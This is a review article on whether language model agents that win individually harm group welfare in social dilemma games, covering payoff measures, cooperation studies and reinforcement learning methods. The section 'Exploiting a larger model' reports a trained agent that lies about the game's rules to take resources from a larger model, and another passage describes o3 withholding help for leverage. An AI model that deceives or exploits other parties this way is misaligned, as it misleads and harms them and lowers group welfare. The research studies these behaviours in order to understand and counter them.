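# Individual success and group welfare in simulations of language model agents

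## What counts as winning, and what counts as the group doing well?

A language model agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that chooses actions in an environment. Some agents choose one move at a time. A program describes the situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the program works out what happens next. Other agents write a strategy once, usually as computer code, and the program runs it. People increasingly use agents to act for them in settings shared with other people's agents, such as negotiations or the division of a common budget.

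Developers routinely test how well a single agent does its job, but they know much less about what happens when many capable agents work side by side. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service that many AI assistants query at the same time. An assistant gets the best result for its own user by sending requests as fast as it can, but when most assistants do this, the service slows down for everyone, even if none of the assistants is faulty or malicious.

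Researchers mostly use simulations to study whether agents that get better at succeeding individually leave the group worse off. They set the payoffs, have several agents play a game, and add up the results. "Succeeding" and "worse off" each have more than one meaning, and the answer can reverse depending on which meaning is used.

### Partners, opponents and the cases in between

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result, the payoff, also depends on what the others choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) uses Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty to show how far players' interests can agree or clash. The two men ride separate trains, cannot talk to each other, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the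 game is zero-sum, meaning one man's gain is the other's loss. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is fully cooperative. If both win something for meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, their interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Schelling calls this a mixed-motive game.

In most situations, the players have some common interest. Two players with two options each can rank the outcomes in 144 distinct ways, and Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the great majority of these include some common interest. Chess, Go and two-player poker, which brought AI research much of its fame, belong to the small minority of games with none.

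Mixed motives don't always do a group much harm. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a football team. Players who care only about winning will pass whenever that is the better choice. If each player also earns a bonus for every goal they score, the game among teammates becomes mixed-motive, because a striker may shoot when passing would have been wiser. Still, the bonus rewards goals, which help the team. The conflict becomes much worse if the opposing manager offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, because players can then earn more by making their own team lose.

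The own-goal offer creates a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. A player cooperates by taking the action that helps the group but leaves that player somewhat worse off, and defects by taking the one that helps that player but harms the group. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the strict definition, which requires that defecting give each player a higher payoff whatever the others do, and that every player be better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

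Dawes, a psychologist, also put numbers on the best-known example, Garrett Hardin's herdsmen on a common pasture. Ten bulls graze the pasture and weigh 1,000 pounds each. Adding an eleventh reduces every bull to 900 pounds. The herdsman who adds it now has two bulls weighing 1,800 pounds in total, up from 1,000, while the total for the pasture drops from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. Dawes contrasts this with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who provide other people's dinner by pursuing their own interest. On Dawes's reading, Hardin and Smith describe different situations rather than disagree about selfishness. Whether an agent's success harms others therefore depends partly on the agent and partly on the game it plays.

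### A public goods game in numbers

The standard laboratory version of a social dilemma is the public goods game, which Willis and colleagues use in the following form. Each player starts with 1 unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. With four players, the payoffs are these:

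| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each player who keeps gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

Everyone gets 2 if all four cooperate and 1 if all four defect. A lone defector gets 2.5, and the other three get 1.5 each. In any row of the table, a contributor who switches to defecting gains 0.5.

Each contributed unit becomes 2 units in the pot, and the contributor gets back 2/n units, where n is the number of agents in the game. Keeping the unit is worth 1, so defecting gains a player 1 − 2/n, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. In their survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) call this the deviation gain, meaning the most a player can add to its own payoff by changing what it does when no other player changes.

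The group's total payoff falls by exactly 1 with each defection, whatever the group size. In a group of four, the other three players lose 0.5 each, while in a group of 64, the other 63 lose about 0.03 each. The larger group therefore nearly doubles the temptation to defect and spreads the loss so thinly that each of the other players is barely affected.

### Earning a lot and earning more than the others

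An agent's absolute payoff is what it earns, and its relative payoff is how that compares with the earnings of the agents it is ranked against. In a single round of a four-player public goods game, defecting improves both, because a lone defector earns more than it would have by contributing and more than any other player.

Over several rounds, a player can outscore the rest of its group and still earn less than it would have by cooperating. Suppose the game runs for 20 rounds and three of the four players practise reciprocity, cooperating only with those who cooperate. The fourth player defects from the start. It earns 2.5 in the first round against the others' 1.5, after which everybody defects and earns 1 a round. The defector finishes first, with 21.5 to the others' 20.5, but it would have earned 40 by contributing throughout. Reciprocity is still a sensible precaution because, as *Learning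 Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, other rational agents will exploit a player who cooperates unconditionally.

A player can even finish first by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off, including itself. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) study a game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, there is some probability of a catastrophe in which all players lose the units they have left. If that probability is 90 percent, and five players pay 20 each while the sixth pays 18, the pool stops at 118. On average, the sixth player then keeps 2.2 units and the others keep 2.0 each. The sixth player comes first, but it would have kept 20 if it had paid 2 more. Huynh and colleagues prove that, unless the catastrophe is certain when the pool falls short,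 a player who pays less than the others has higher expected earnings than they do, whether or not the group reaches its target.

Ranking players can also create a conflict where the payoffs contain none. Suppose two players in a public goods game each have one unit to keep or contribute, and the experimenter triples the pot and splits it equally. If both contribute, each gets 3. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 1.5 and the other player gets 2.5. Contributing is therefore the better choice for a player who counts only their own units, but keeping the unit puts a player ahead of a partner who contributes. An agent that cares about finishing first will give up half a unit to make its partner lose one and a half. Biologists call this spite, and *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) discusses a model by Morgan and Steglitz in which it can spread because success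 depends on local comparisons, not on how an agent does in the whole population.

*Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) defines, for any symmetric two-player game, a "relative payoff game" in which each player's score is its own payoff minus the other's. Because one player's lead is the other's deficit, the new game is always zero-sum, as *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) makes explicit. Two agents that score themselves only by relative payoff therefore have no reason to cooperate, however much both could gain by cooperating in the original game. Dawes cites experiments in which some human subjects also apparently tried to widen the gap between their own payoff and the other person's.

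### Three ways to score a group

By default, group welfare means the sum of payoffs, shown in the last column of the table above. To compare games of different sizes, Willis and colleagues rescale this sum into welfare efficiency, where 0 is the lowest total the game allows and 1 is the highest. In the public goods game, welfare efficiency equals the share of players who contribute, so it is 0.75 when three out of four contribute.

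That neat match between cooperation and welfare does not hold everywhere. Willis and colleagues also use a threshold game in which contributing costs 1 and every player receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. With four players, two contributors produce a total of 10, since all four collect the benefit and two of them keep their unit as well. Four contributors produce only 8. A single contributor produces 3, which is worse than the 4 that the group gets if nobody bothers. Counting cooperative moves would rank these outcomes wrongly. (The threshold game also fails Dawes's strict test, because a player whose contribution tips the balance gains by making it. Researchers commonly call it a social dilemma anyway.)

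The sum has a familiar weakness: it is blind to who gets what. One alternative is to score an outcome by the payoff of the worst-off player, an idea that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. Another is to multiply the payoffs, which rewards a high total but punishes a lopsided one. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, define all three for games between two agents. They can disagree completely, as three invented outcomes show:

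| Payoffs of the two players | Sum | Worst-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | **10** | 1 | 9 |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | 3 | **18** |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Measures of group welfare also disagree within the public goods game. When one player contributes instead of none, the sum of payoffs rises from 4 to 5 and their product from 1 to about 1.7, but the lowest payoff, now the contributor's, falls from 1 to 0.5.

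Multiplying payoffs can mislead when some are negative. If two players both lose 5, the product is 25, which is higher than the 16 they would get from gaining 4 each. Cobben and colleagues, whose payoffs run from −10 to 10, avoid this by subtracting each player's lowest possible payoff in the game before multiplying.

The choice of measure matters less often in practice than the invented example suggests. The three measures give the same best outcomes in 90 percent of the 1,535 scenarios that Cobben and colleagues built. All the exceptions are games of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer badly if neither does. In these games, the sum is often the same for mutual restraint and one-sided surrender, while the other two measures rank mutual restraint higher. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation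 through Scoreable Games*, applied the same three measures to negotiations among six parties to check that a high total did not conceal five agents ganging up on the sixth. They found that the three measures largely rose and fell together.

These results make the sum a reasonable default, but it could still mislead. Cobben and colleagues studied only symmetric games, in which both players face the same options and payoffs, and this leaves little room for an outcome that is best in total but terrible for one side. A market of buyers and sellers is not symmetric, so such an outcome could be more likely there.

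### Whose payoffs go into the total

The result of any of these measures can depend on who is counted. Suppose that each contribution in the four-player public goods game also costs outsiders 1.5 units, say through pollution. Full cooperation still gives the players 8 units, their best possible total, but it costs the outsiders 6. That leaves a combined total of 2 units, the worst possible, compared with 4 under full defection.

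Dafoe and colleagues observe that adding a third player to a game of pure conflict typically gives two players a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders, and the standard example is sellers who jointly keep prices high at the buyers' expense. A study that adds up only the sellers' profits would count their success as a gain in group welfare.

A benchmark's scoring rule can also count a negotiation as a success when one party ends up below its own minimum score. In the negotiation game that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues examined, a deal is acceptable if at least five of the six parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum.

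### Making agents succeed

Agents can become more successful through optimization or selection. Optimization means changing one agent so that it scores higher, either by training it or by rewriting its prompt (the text that tells the model what to do). Selection means keeping or copying the higher-scoring agents in a population without changing any of them. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, 512 imaginary users each run an assistant. From time to time, a user compares results with another user picked at random and may switch to the other's setup. A larger advantage for the other user makes a switch more likely but never certain. In the main experiment, even the largest possible gap gives a probability of only about 73 percent.

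Ordinary training on an agent's own reward is based on absolute payoff, since it favours whatever earns that agent more than its alternatives would have, while selection compares agents with one another. The two can overlap, because a developer can also train an agent to beat its opponents. In population experiments, the effect of selection depends on population size, the number of agents compared and copied. If the population is a single mixed group playing the public goods game, the top earners are always defectors. But if it consists of a group of four contributors and a group of four defectors, the contributors earn 2 each and the defectors 1, so copying the top earners across both groups spreads cooperation.

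With these definitions, an experiment can test how individual success affects group welfare. The experimenter measures group welfare in a game among ordinary agents, then makes one or more agents more successful, by optimization or selection, and measures group welfare again with the same rules and group size. Group welfare falls in the Hardin case and rises in the Smith case.

Such an experiment is a good test only if the changed agent earns more than it did before against the same partners. An agent instructed to be selfish may just be bad at the game, and its failures are little evidence about success. The number of agents that change also matters. If one agent in a cooperative group of four learns to defect, its payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 and the group's total falls from 8 to 7. If all four learn to defect, each gets 1. Each agent's change raised its own payoff at the time, but all four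 end up poorer, so final payoffs alone would hide that individual success drove the decline. Weaker evidence comes from tournaments in which researchers rank existing models by earnings and check whether the leaders cooperate. A ranking shows what goes along with success among those models, but not what would happen if someone pushed one of them to win more.

Du and colleagues expected, based on earlier work on agents that learn by trial and error, that training each agent on its own reward in mixed-motive games would be unlikely to produce good outcomes for the group unless some added mechanism supported cooperation. Language models complicate this prediction because they already have habits of play before anyone trains them to win. Any harm or benefit from that training must therefore be measured as a change from those habits.

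## How do language models behave before anyone optimizes them to win?

Before anyone trains them to win, some language models give nearly everything they have to the group and others give almost nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed both behaviors in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where seven agents at a time, all running on the same model, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins one of two groups. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into that group's pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split equally among the members. If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it and raises the group's combined holdings by 0.6 tokens.

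In one of the two groups, members can also spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. Each token spent on rewarding another member gives that member 1 token, and each token spent on punishing a member takes 3 away. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if all contribute everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. The prompt includes these rules but no goal for the agents.

Five of the nine entries below are reasoning models, which developers train to work through many steps before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini appears three times because users can set how much it reasons.

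| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens contributed, of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or fewer | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | yes | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
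| o3-mini, medium | yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | yes | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Llama's contributions matched those of people in the original experiment, who gave 18.3 tokens on average. But people punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided the group with sanctions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero.

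Groups that contributed more did not always earn more. Before sanctions, an agent earns on average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, which comes to about 51 tokens a round for Llama agents, but they ended up with 46.8. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so the loss must come from punishments, each of which destroys 4 tokens in total. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned the most. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than any of the five reasoning models but earned less than three of them.

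This evidence against reasoning models is weaker than it appears in the table. All the reasoning models tested came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting were each run only once. The experiments also date from early 2025, several generations of models ago.

### Newer models

Among later models, reasoning models are not consistently more selfish than ordinary ones. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of a social dilemma.

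Cooperation fell from one generation to the next among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. It rose among Google's models, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

These rates depend partly on the opponents. The cheaper models played one another as well as simple programs, while most of the strongest models played only the programs, and each program only once. Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocated, cooperating 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner had defected, so its average would drop against opponents that defected more often. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated with any opponent.

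### What happens when the payoffs grow?

In classical game theory, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number doesn't change which choice is best. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are penalties. Each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and had five models each play against a copy of itself.

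Evolutionary game theory does predict a change, because its standard models have players copy higher earners, as the users do in the simulations of Willis and colleagues. In the version that Han and colleagues used for comparison, a player has about a 73 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 points more. Multiplying all payoffs by ten widens the gap to 100 points and makes copying almost certain, while dividing the original payoffs by a hundred brings the chance close to 50 percent. Larger payoffs thus strengthen selection, which in this game favours players who always defect.

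Pooled across the five models, the results showed the opposite trend, with fewer agents playing like unconditional defectors as payoffs grew. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano drove this reversal. Grok 4.20 mostly defected at the smallest payoffs and cooperated up to 91 percent of the time at larger ones, while GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate ranged from 44 to 68 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied by about 8 percentage points, and Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as payoffs grew.

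The evolutionary prediction concerns strategies that spread through a population by imitation, and no agent in this experiment copied another, so the reversal does not refute it. The models were probably not responding to higher stakes either, because most of the change happened at or below the original scale. Penalties in that range include values such as 0.02, and these unfamiliar-looking numbers may explain part of the change.

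The English prompt also instructed each agent to minimize its own penalty and told it either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. The game's story may be part of the reason, because in a criminal interrogation "cooperative" might suggest helping the police, which would mean defecting. It cannot fully explain the result, because Claude and Gemini followed the instruction as intended at larger payoffs.

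### Why studies disagree

Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in the game with sanctions, but in Affonso's tests it cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22 percent after its partner had defected. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 percent of the time in Affonso's tests, but it cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025).

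One difference is how the prompts describe the choice. Li and Shirado's agents could "give" 100 points to a partner, who would receive double, or "keep" them. Affonso's agents saw a list of payoffs and chose between two arbitrary letters. Bare numbers seem to encourage defection. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91 percent of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, keeping the story but adding numerical payoffs reduced the share of choices that served the total payoff by 10.6 percentage points.

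A prompt that sets a selfish goal can also contain moral language. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes two versions of a prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs, both of which tell the agent to maximize its own points. One version calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other offers a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". An agent that cooperates in the second version may be avoiding the word "exploit" rather than weighing the payoffs.

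Even a morally neutral change in wording can affect how models behave. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that a suggested contribution influences models much more when it is worded like an instruction than like a permission. The same model could go from mostly ignoring the suggestion to mostly following it, so a test with a single prompt can't reliably show whether a model is cooperative or selfish.

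An agent in a repeated game may cooperate only to keep its partner cooperating, so the number of rounds matters. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate was 87 percent in the first round, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, and fell to zero in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Like the last round, a one-shot game has no later round in which to retaliate, and the benchmark CoopEval likewise found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas.

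How much of the past an agent can see also affects how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout always cooperated in a public goods game when it saw no history, but only about 70 percent of the time when it saw 80 past rounds. Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, regardless of how much history it saw.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

The strongest evidence that it does comes from Li and Shirado, who compared models from four developers with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 one-shot public goods games.

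| Without reasoning | Contributions | With reasoning | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93 |

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

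Most of these pairs cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because the two models, such as GPT-4o and o1, also differ in other training. Li and Shirado therefore also prompted GPT-4o to write out its reasoning. With 15 steps, its contributions fell from 96 percent to 33 percent. The model's training hadn't changed, so writing out the steps must have caused the drop. The prompt had not said whose points mattered, but the last step in one of the shorter chains was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the model can evidently add a missing goal as it reasons.

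Reasoning does not always make a model act selfishly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model in the table tested with reasoning both off and on, remained highly cooperative. In the game with sanctions, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, though its earnings fell.

Greater capability does not appear to be the cause either. Affonso found that a developer's larger models often cooperated more than its smaller ones. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6 percent, while Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 percent of the time and its small Haiku models about 40 percent. Different opponents may account for some of these gaps, but if capability made models more selfish, the larger models should have cooperated less.

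A weak model's choices are also harder to interpret. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a game in which cooperating is the best choice for each player whatever the other does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time. Older models did so less reliably, which suggests that they sometimes misjudged the payoffs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) similarly distinguishes inability from unwillingness to cooperate, using a task in which agents lose nothing by helping others. GPT-4.1-mini did badly through lack of skill, whereas OpenAI's o3 explicitly decided to withhold help and wrote about "leverage" and its "bargaining position".

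In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined such written reasoning systematically by having 11 models and 50 people play 24 mixed-motive games. They scored actions, stated reasoning and messages to other players separately, each out of 100. In the hardest games, which involve hidden information, the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94 for its reasoning but only 58 for its messages, a pattern they call "overthink-undercommunicate". People scored about 78 for reasoning and 85 for messages.

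The action scores give little sign that reasoning models are generally more selfish. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Speciale scored 92 and the ordinary DeepSeek V3.2 scored 85, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro differed by one point. These scores combine several measures, including payoffs, so they are not cooperation rates. Scoring the written reasons separately helps to spot an agent that cooperates while writing about how it will later take advantage of its partner. But the written reasons may not reflect what produced the choice. The model that graded them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the players.

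The goal in the prompt seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's one-shot game, where the prompt set no goal. But it served the group well in the simulation in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), where the prompt asked agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the group's total. In that simulation, 225 agents choose among nine neighbourhoods. An agent's satisfaction is highest when its neighbourhood is half full, and slight crowding lowers it less than slight emptiness does. An agent in a sparse neighbourhood can therefore gain by moving to a crowded one even when the move lowers total satisfaction. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the highest possible total, and about half of their moves helped the group without benefiting the agent that moved.

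With the same instructions, o1-mini and o3-mini reached only about 86 percent of the best total. All four are reasoning models, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. Wording also affects o1-mini's choices. In a single run, the share of its choices that contributed 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69 percent to 46 percent when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recast their game as a community project and mentioned the community's overall success.

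Training and the stated goal therefore explain these results better than capability does. Training appears to shape which goal a model pursues when the prompt names none, and reasoning gives the model more chances to act on that goal. Separating the effects of training and the stated goal would require changing only the stated goal, with the same model and game. Affonso planned such a comparison but did not run it at scale.

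## What happens when models are trained to maximize their own payoff?

Language models trained to maximize their own payoff in a social dilemma usually end up defecting, even if they cooperated before training. The most detailed evidence comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, in which Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games.

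### How the training works

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error. The model acts, a program scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. The score can be anything a program can record, including wins in a hidden-role game or approval from an audience. Piche and colleagues used each agent's own points and repeated four steps:

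1. The model plays many ten-round games in self-play.
2. For each move, the program adds up the points that the agent earned from that round to the end of the game, counting later rounds slightly less.
3. The program subtracts the average for the same round in other games that began with the same random draws. The difference is the move's advantage.
4. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

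This is a multi-agent version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models.

The second step does capture some effects on the partner, because an agent's total falls if its partner retaliates later in the same game. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, an agent facing tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30 points by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. An agent that met such partners from the start would have good reason to cooperate.

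The four steps leave out the partner's own learning. Each update treats the partner's strategy as fixed. If defecting earns slightly more against that current strategy, training makes the agent defect more, and the partner's training likewise makes the partner defect more. Both then earn less. But the third step compares each game only with others from the same stage of training, so the average falls along with everyone's earnings, and defecting still has a positive advantage.

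### Three games and one result

The first game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers removed the game's name and called the actions A and B so that models could not simply recite a strategy from their training data.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. Each player states how many of each kind it wants to keep. If the claims for a kind exceed the supply, the players split the supply in proportion to their claims. The players' combined payoff is highest when every item goes to the player who values it more.

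Trust-and-Split, the third game, adds private information and conversation. Each player privately receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message and claims some number of coins, and then both see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

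If both players claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing instead, it gives up 5 points and its partner gains 50. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so two players who always yield when they have the losing hand average 50 points a round, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything.

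Every model family ended up at the greedy payoff in all three games. In Split No-Comm, agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even those worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The Split No-Comm prompt told agents to maximize their own points from the start, so a new instruction doesn't explain the change in that game.

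How much group welfare fell depended on how much the models earned before training. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy payoff and then earned less. In the other two games, the Llama and Gemma models started with low earnings and went straight to greedy play, while the Qwen models briefly earned more before falling back. The untrained Qwen model seems to have earned only about 27 points a round in Trust-and-Split, since a training run that stalled near the model's original behavior ended at that level. Training on its own payoff therefore left that pair's earnings roughly unchanged, though each agent could have earned about 20 more points.

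### Why a tiny gain is enough

Piche and colleagues showed that those points were attainable by training other copies of the same Qwen model with each agent rewarded for the two players' total score. The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named in each row.

| | Partner trained on its own payoff | Partner trained on summed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trained on its own payoff** | 27.5 | 50.6 |
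| **Agent trained on summed rewards** | 17.5 | 49.9 |

An agent that exploits a cooperator gets only 0.7 points more than it would by cooperating, while the cooperator loses 32.4. Training an agent on its own payoff still favours greed, because the partner's loss isn't part of that payoff. Greed has a larger advantage when the partner is already greedy, since the agent then gets 27.5 points by being greedy and 17.5 by cooperating. The pair's total falls from 99.8 when both cooperate to 68.1 when one is greedy and 55 when both are.

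Under the rules of the game, a cooperator always has a small incentive to become greedy. It differs from a greedy player only in the rounds where it has the losing hand. If its partner claims all ten coins in those rounds, claiming all ten too gains it 5 points each time, or an average of 2.5 points a round over the whole game, whatever the partner does when the hands are reversed. Only retaliation in later rounds could make the extra claim unprofitable, and the untrained models evidently did not retaliate reliably enough.

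Summed rewards are only a partial solution, because an agent trained on them always plays with a partner that is also working for the total and never learns to deal with a greedy one. Under the game's rules, a perfect cooperator would average 25 points against a player who always claims everything. The trained cooperators got 17.5, so they gave away more than cooperation required.

### Exploiting a larger model

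Training against a fixed partner can teach an agent to deceive it. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 17 times as large, set to low reasoning effort. The small model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to take advantage of the large one, and the gap between their earnings kept growing.

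One of the trained agent's methods was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the exchange the researchers reproduce, GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider whether the other player might be lying.

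When the lie gets the agent all ten coins instead of five, the agent gains 5 points and its partner loses 50, so their combined score falls by 45. The lie works only on a partner whose claims depend on what it is told, which may be why the greedy agents in self-play didn't lie to each other.

A Qwen agent also learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, although the researchers could afford only one run. Both targets used little reasoning, and neither could learn from one game to the next. More careful models might notice the false claim, but a company's deployed agent could face the same problem if it stays fixed while a rival can practise against it thousands of times.

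### Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that take into account how an agent's moves affect what its partner learns. Agents trained with LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned to play tit-for-tat by modelling the partner's next learning step. LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes the method impractical for language models.

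Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a cheaper method that changes only the number deciding how strongly training encourages a move. Ordinary training uses the agent's own advantage. For agent 1's move in round t, Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [γ × A₁(t−1) + γ² × A₁(t−2) + …]

- **A₁(t)** is agent 1's own advantage in round t, as in ordinary training.
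- **A₂(t)** is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the partner earns more from that round onward than it does in comparable games.
- **The bracket** adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight.
- **γ** is a number slightly below 1 that sets how quickly earlier rounds fade.
- **β** sets the strength of the whole added term. If β is 0, only ordinary training remains.

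Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +4 for its partner, that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and that only one round has been played before this one. If agent 1's advantage in that round was +2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 × 1.8, or 3.24. The total is 2.24, so training makes cooperating more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −4.24, and training makes cooperating less likely. The agent's recent advantages are used as a measure of how well its partner has treated it, so multiplying them by the partner's current advantage encourages reciprocity.

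With more than two players, the method adds a term like this for each of the others (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). The trained agent needs no special information to play, but training it requires the other players' rewards. A developer has these rewards in self-play, but rival companies would probably not share theirs.

In Trust-and-Split, Qwen agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 points each when they played one another, about 83 percent of the best possible result. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2 points to their partners' 30.0, a far smaller loss than the agents trained on summed rewards suffered. They were not entirely fair to the agents trained on summed rewards, which cooperate unconditionally, and earned 44.9 points to those agents' 37.1.

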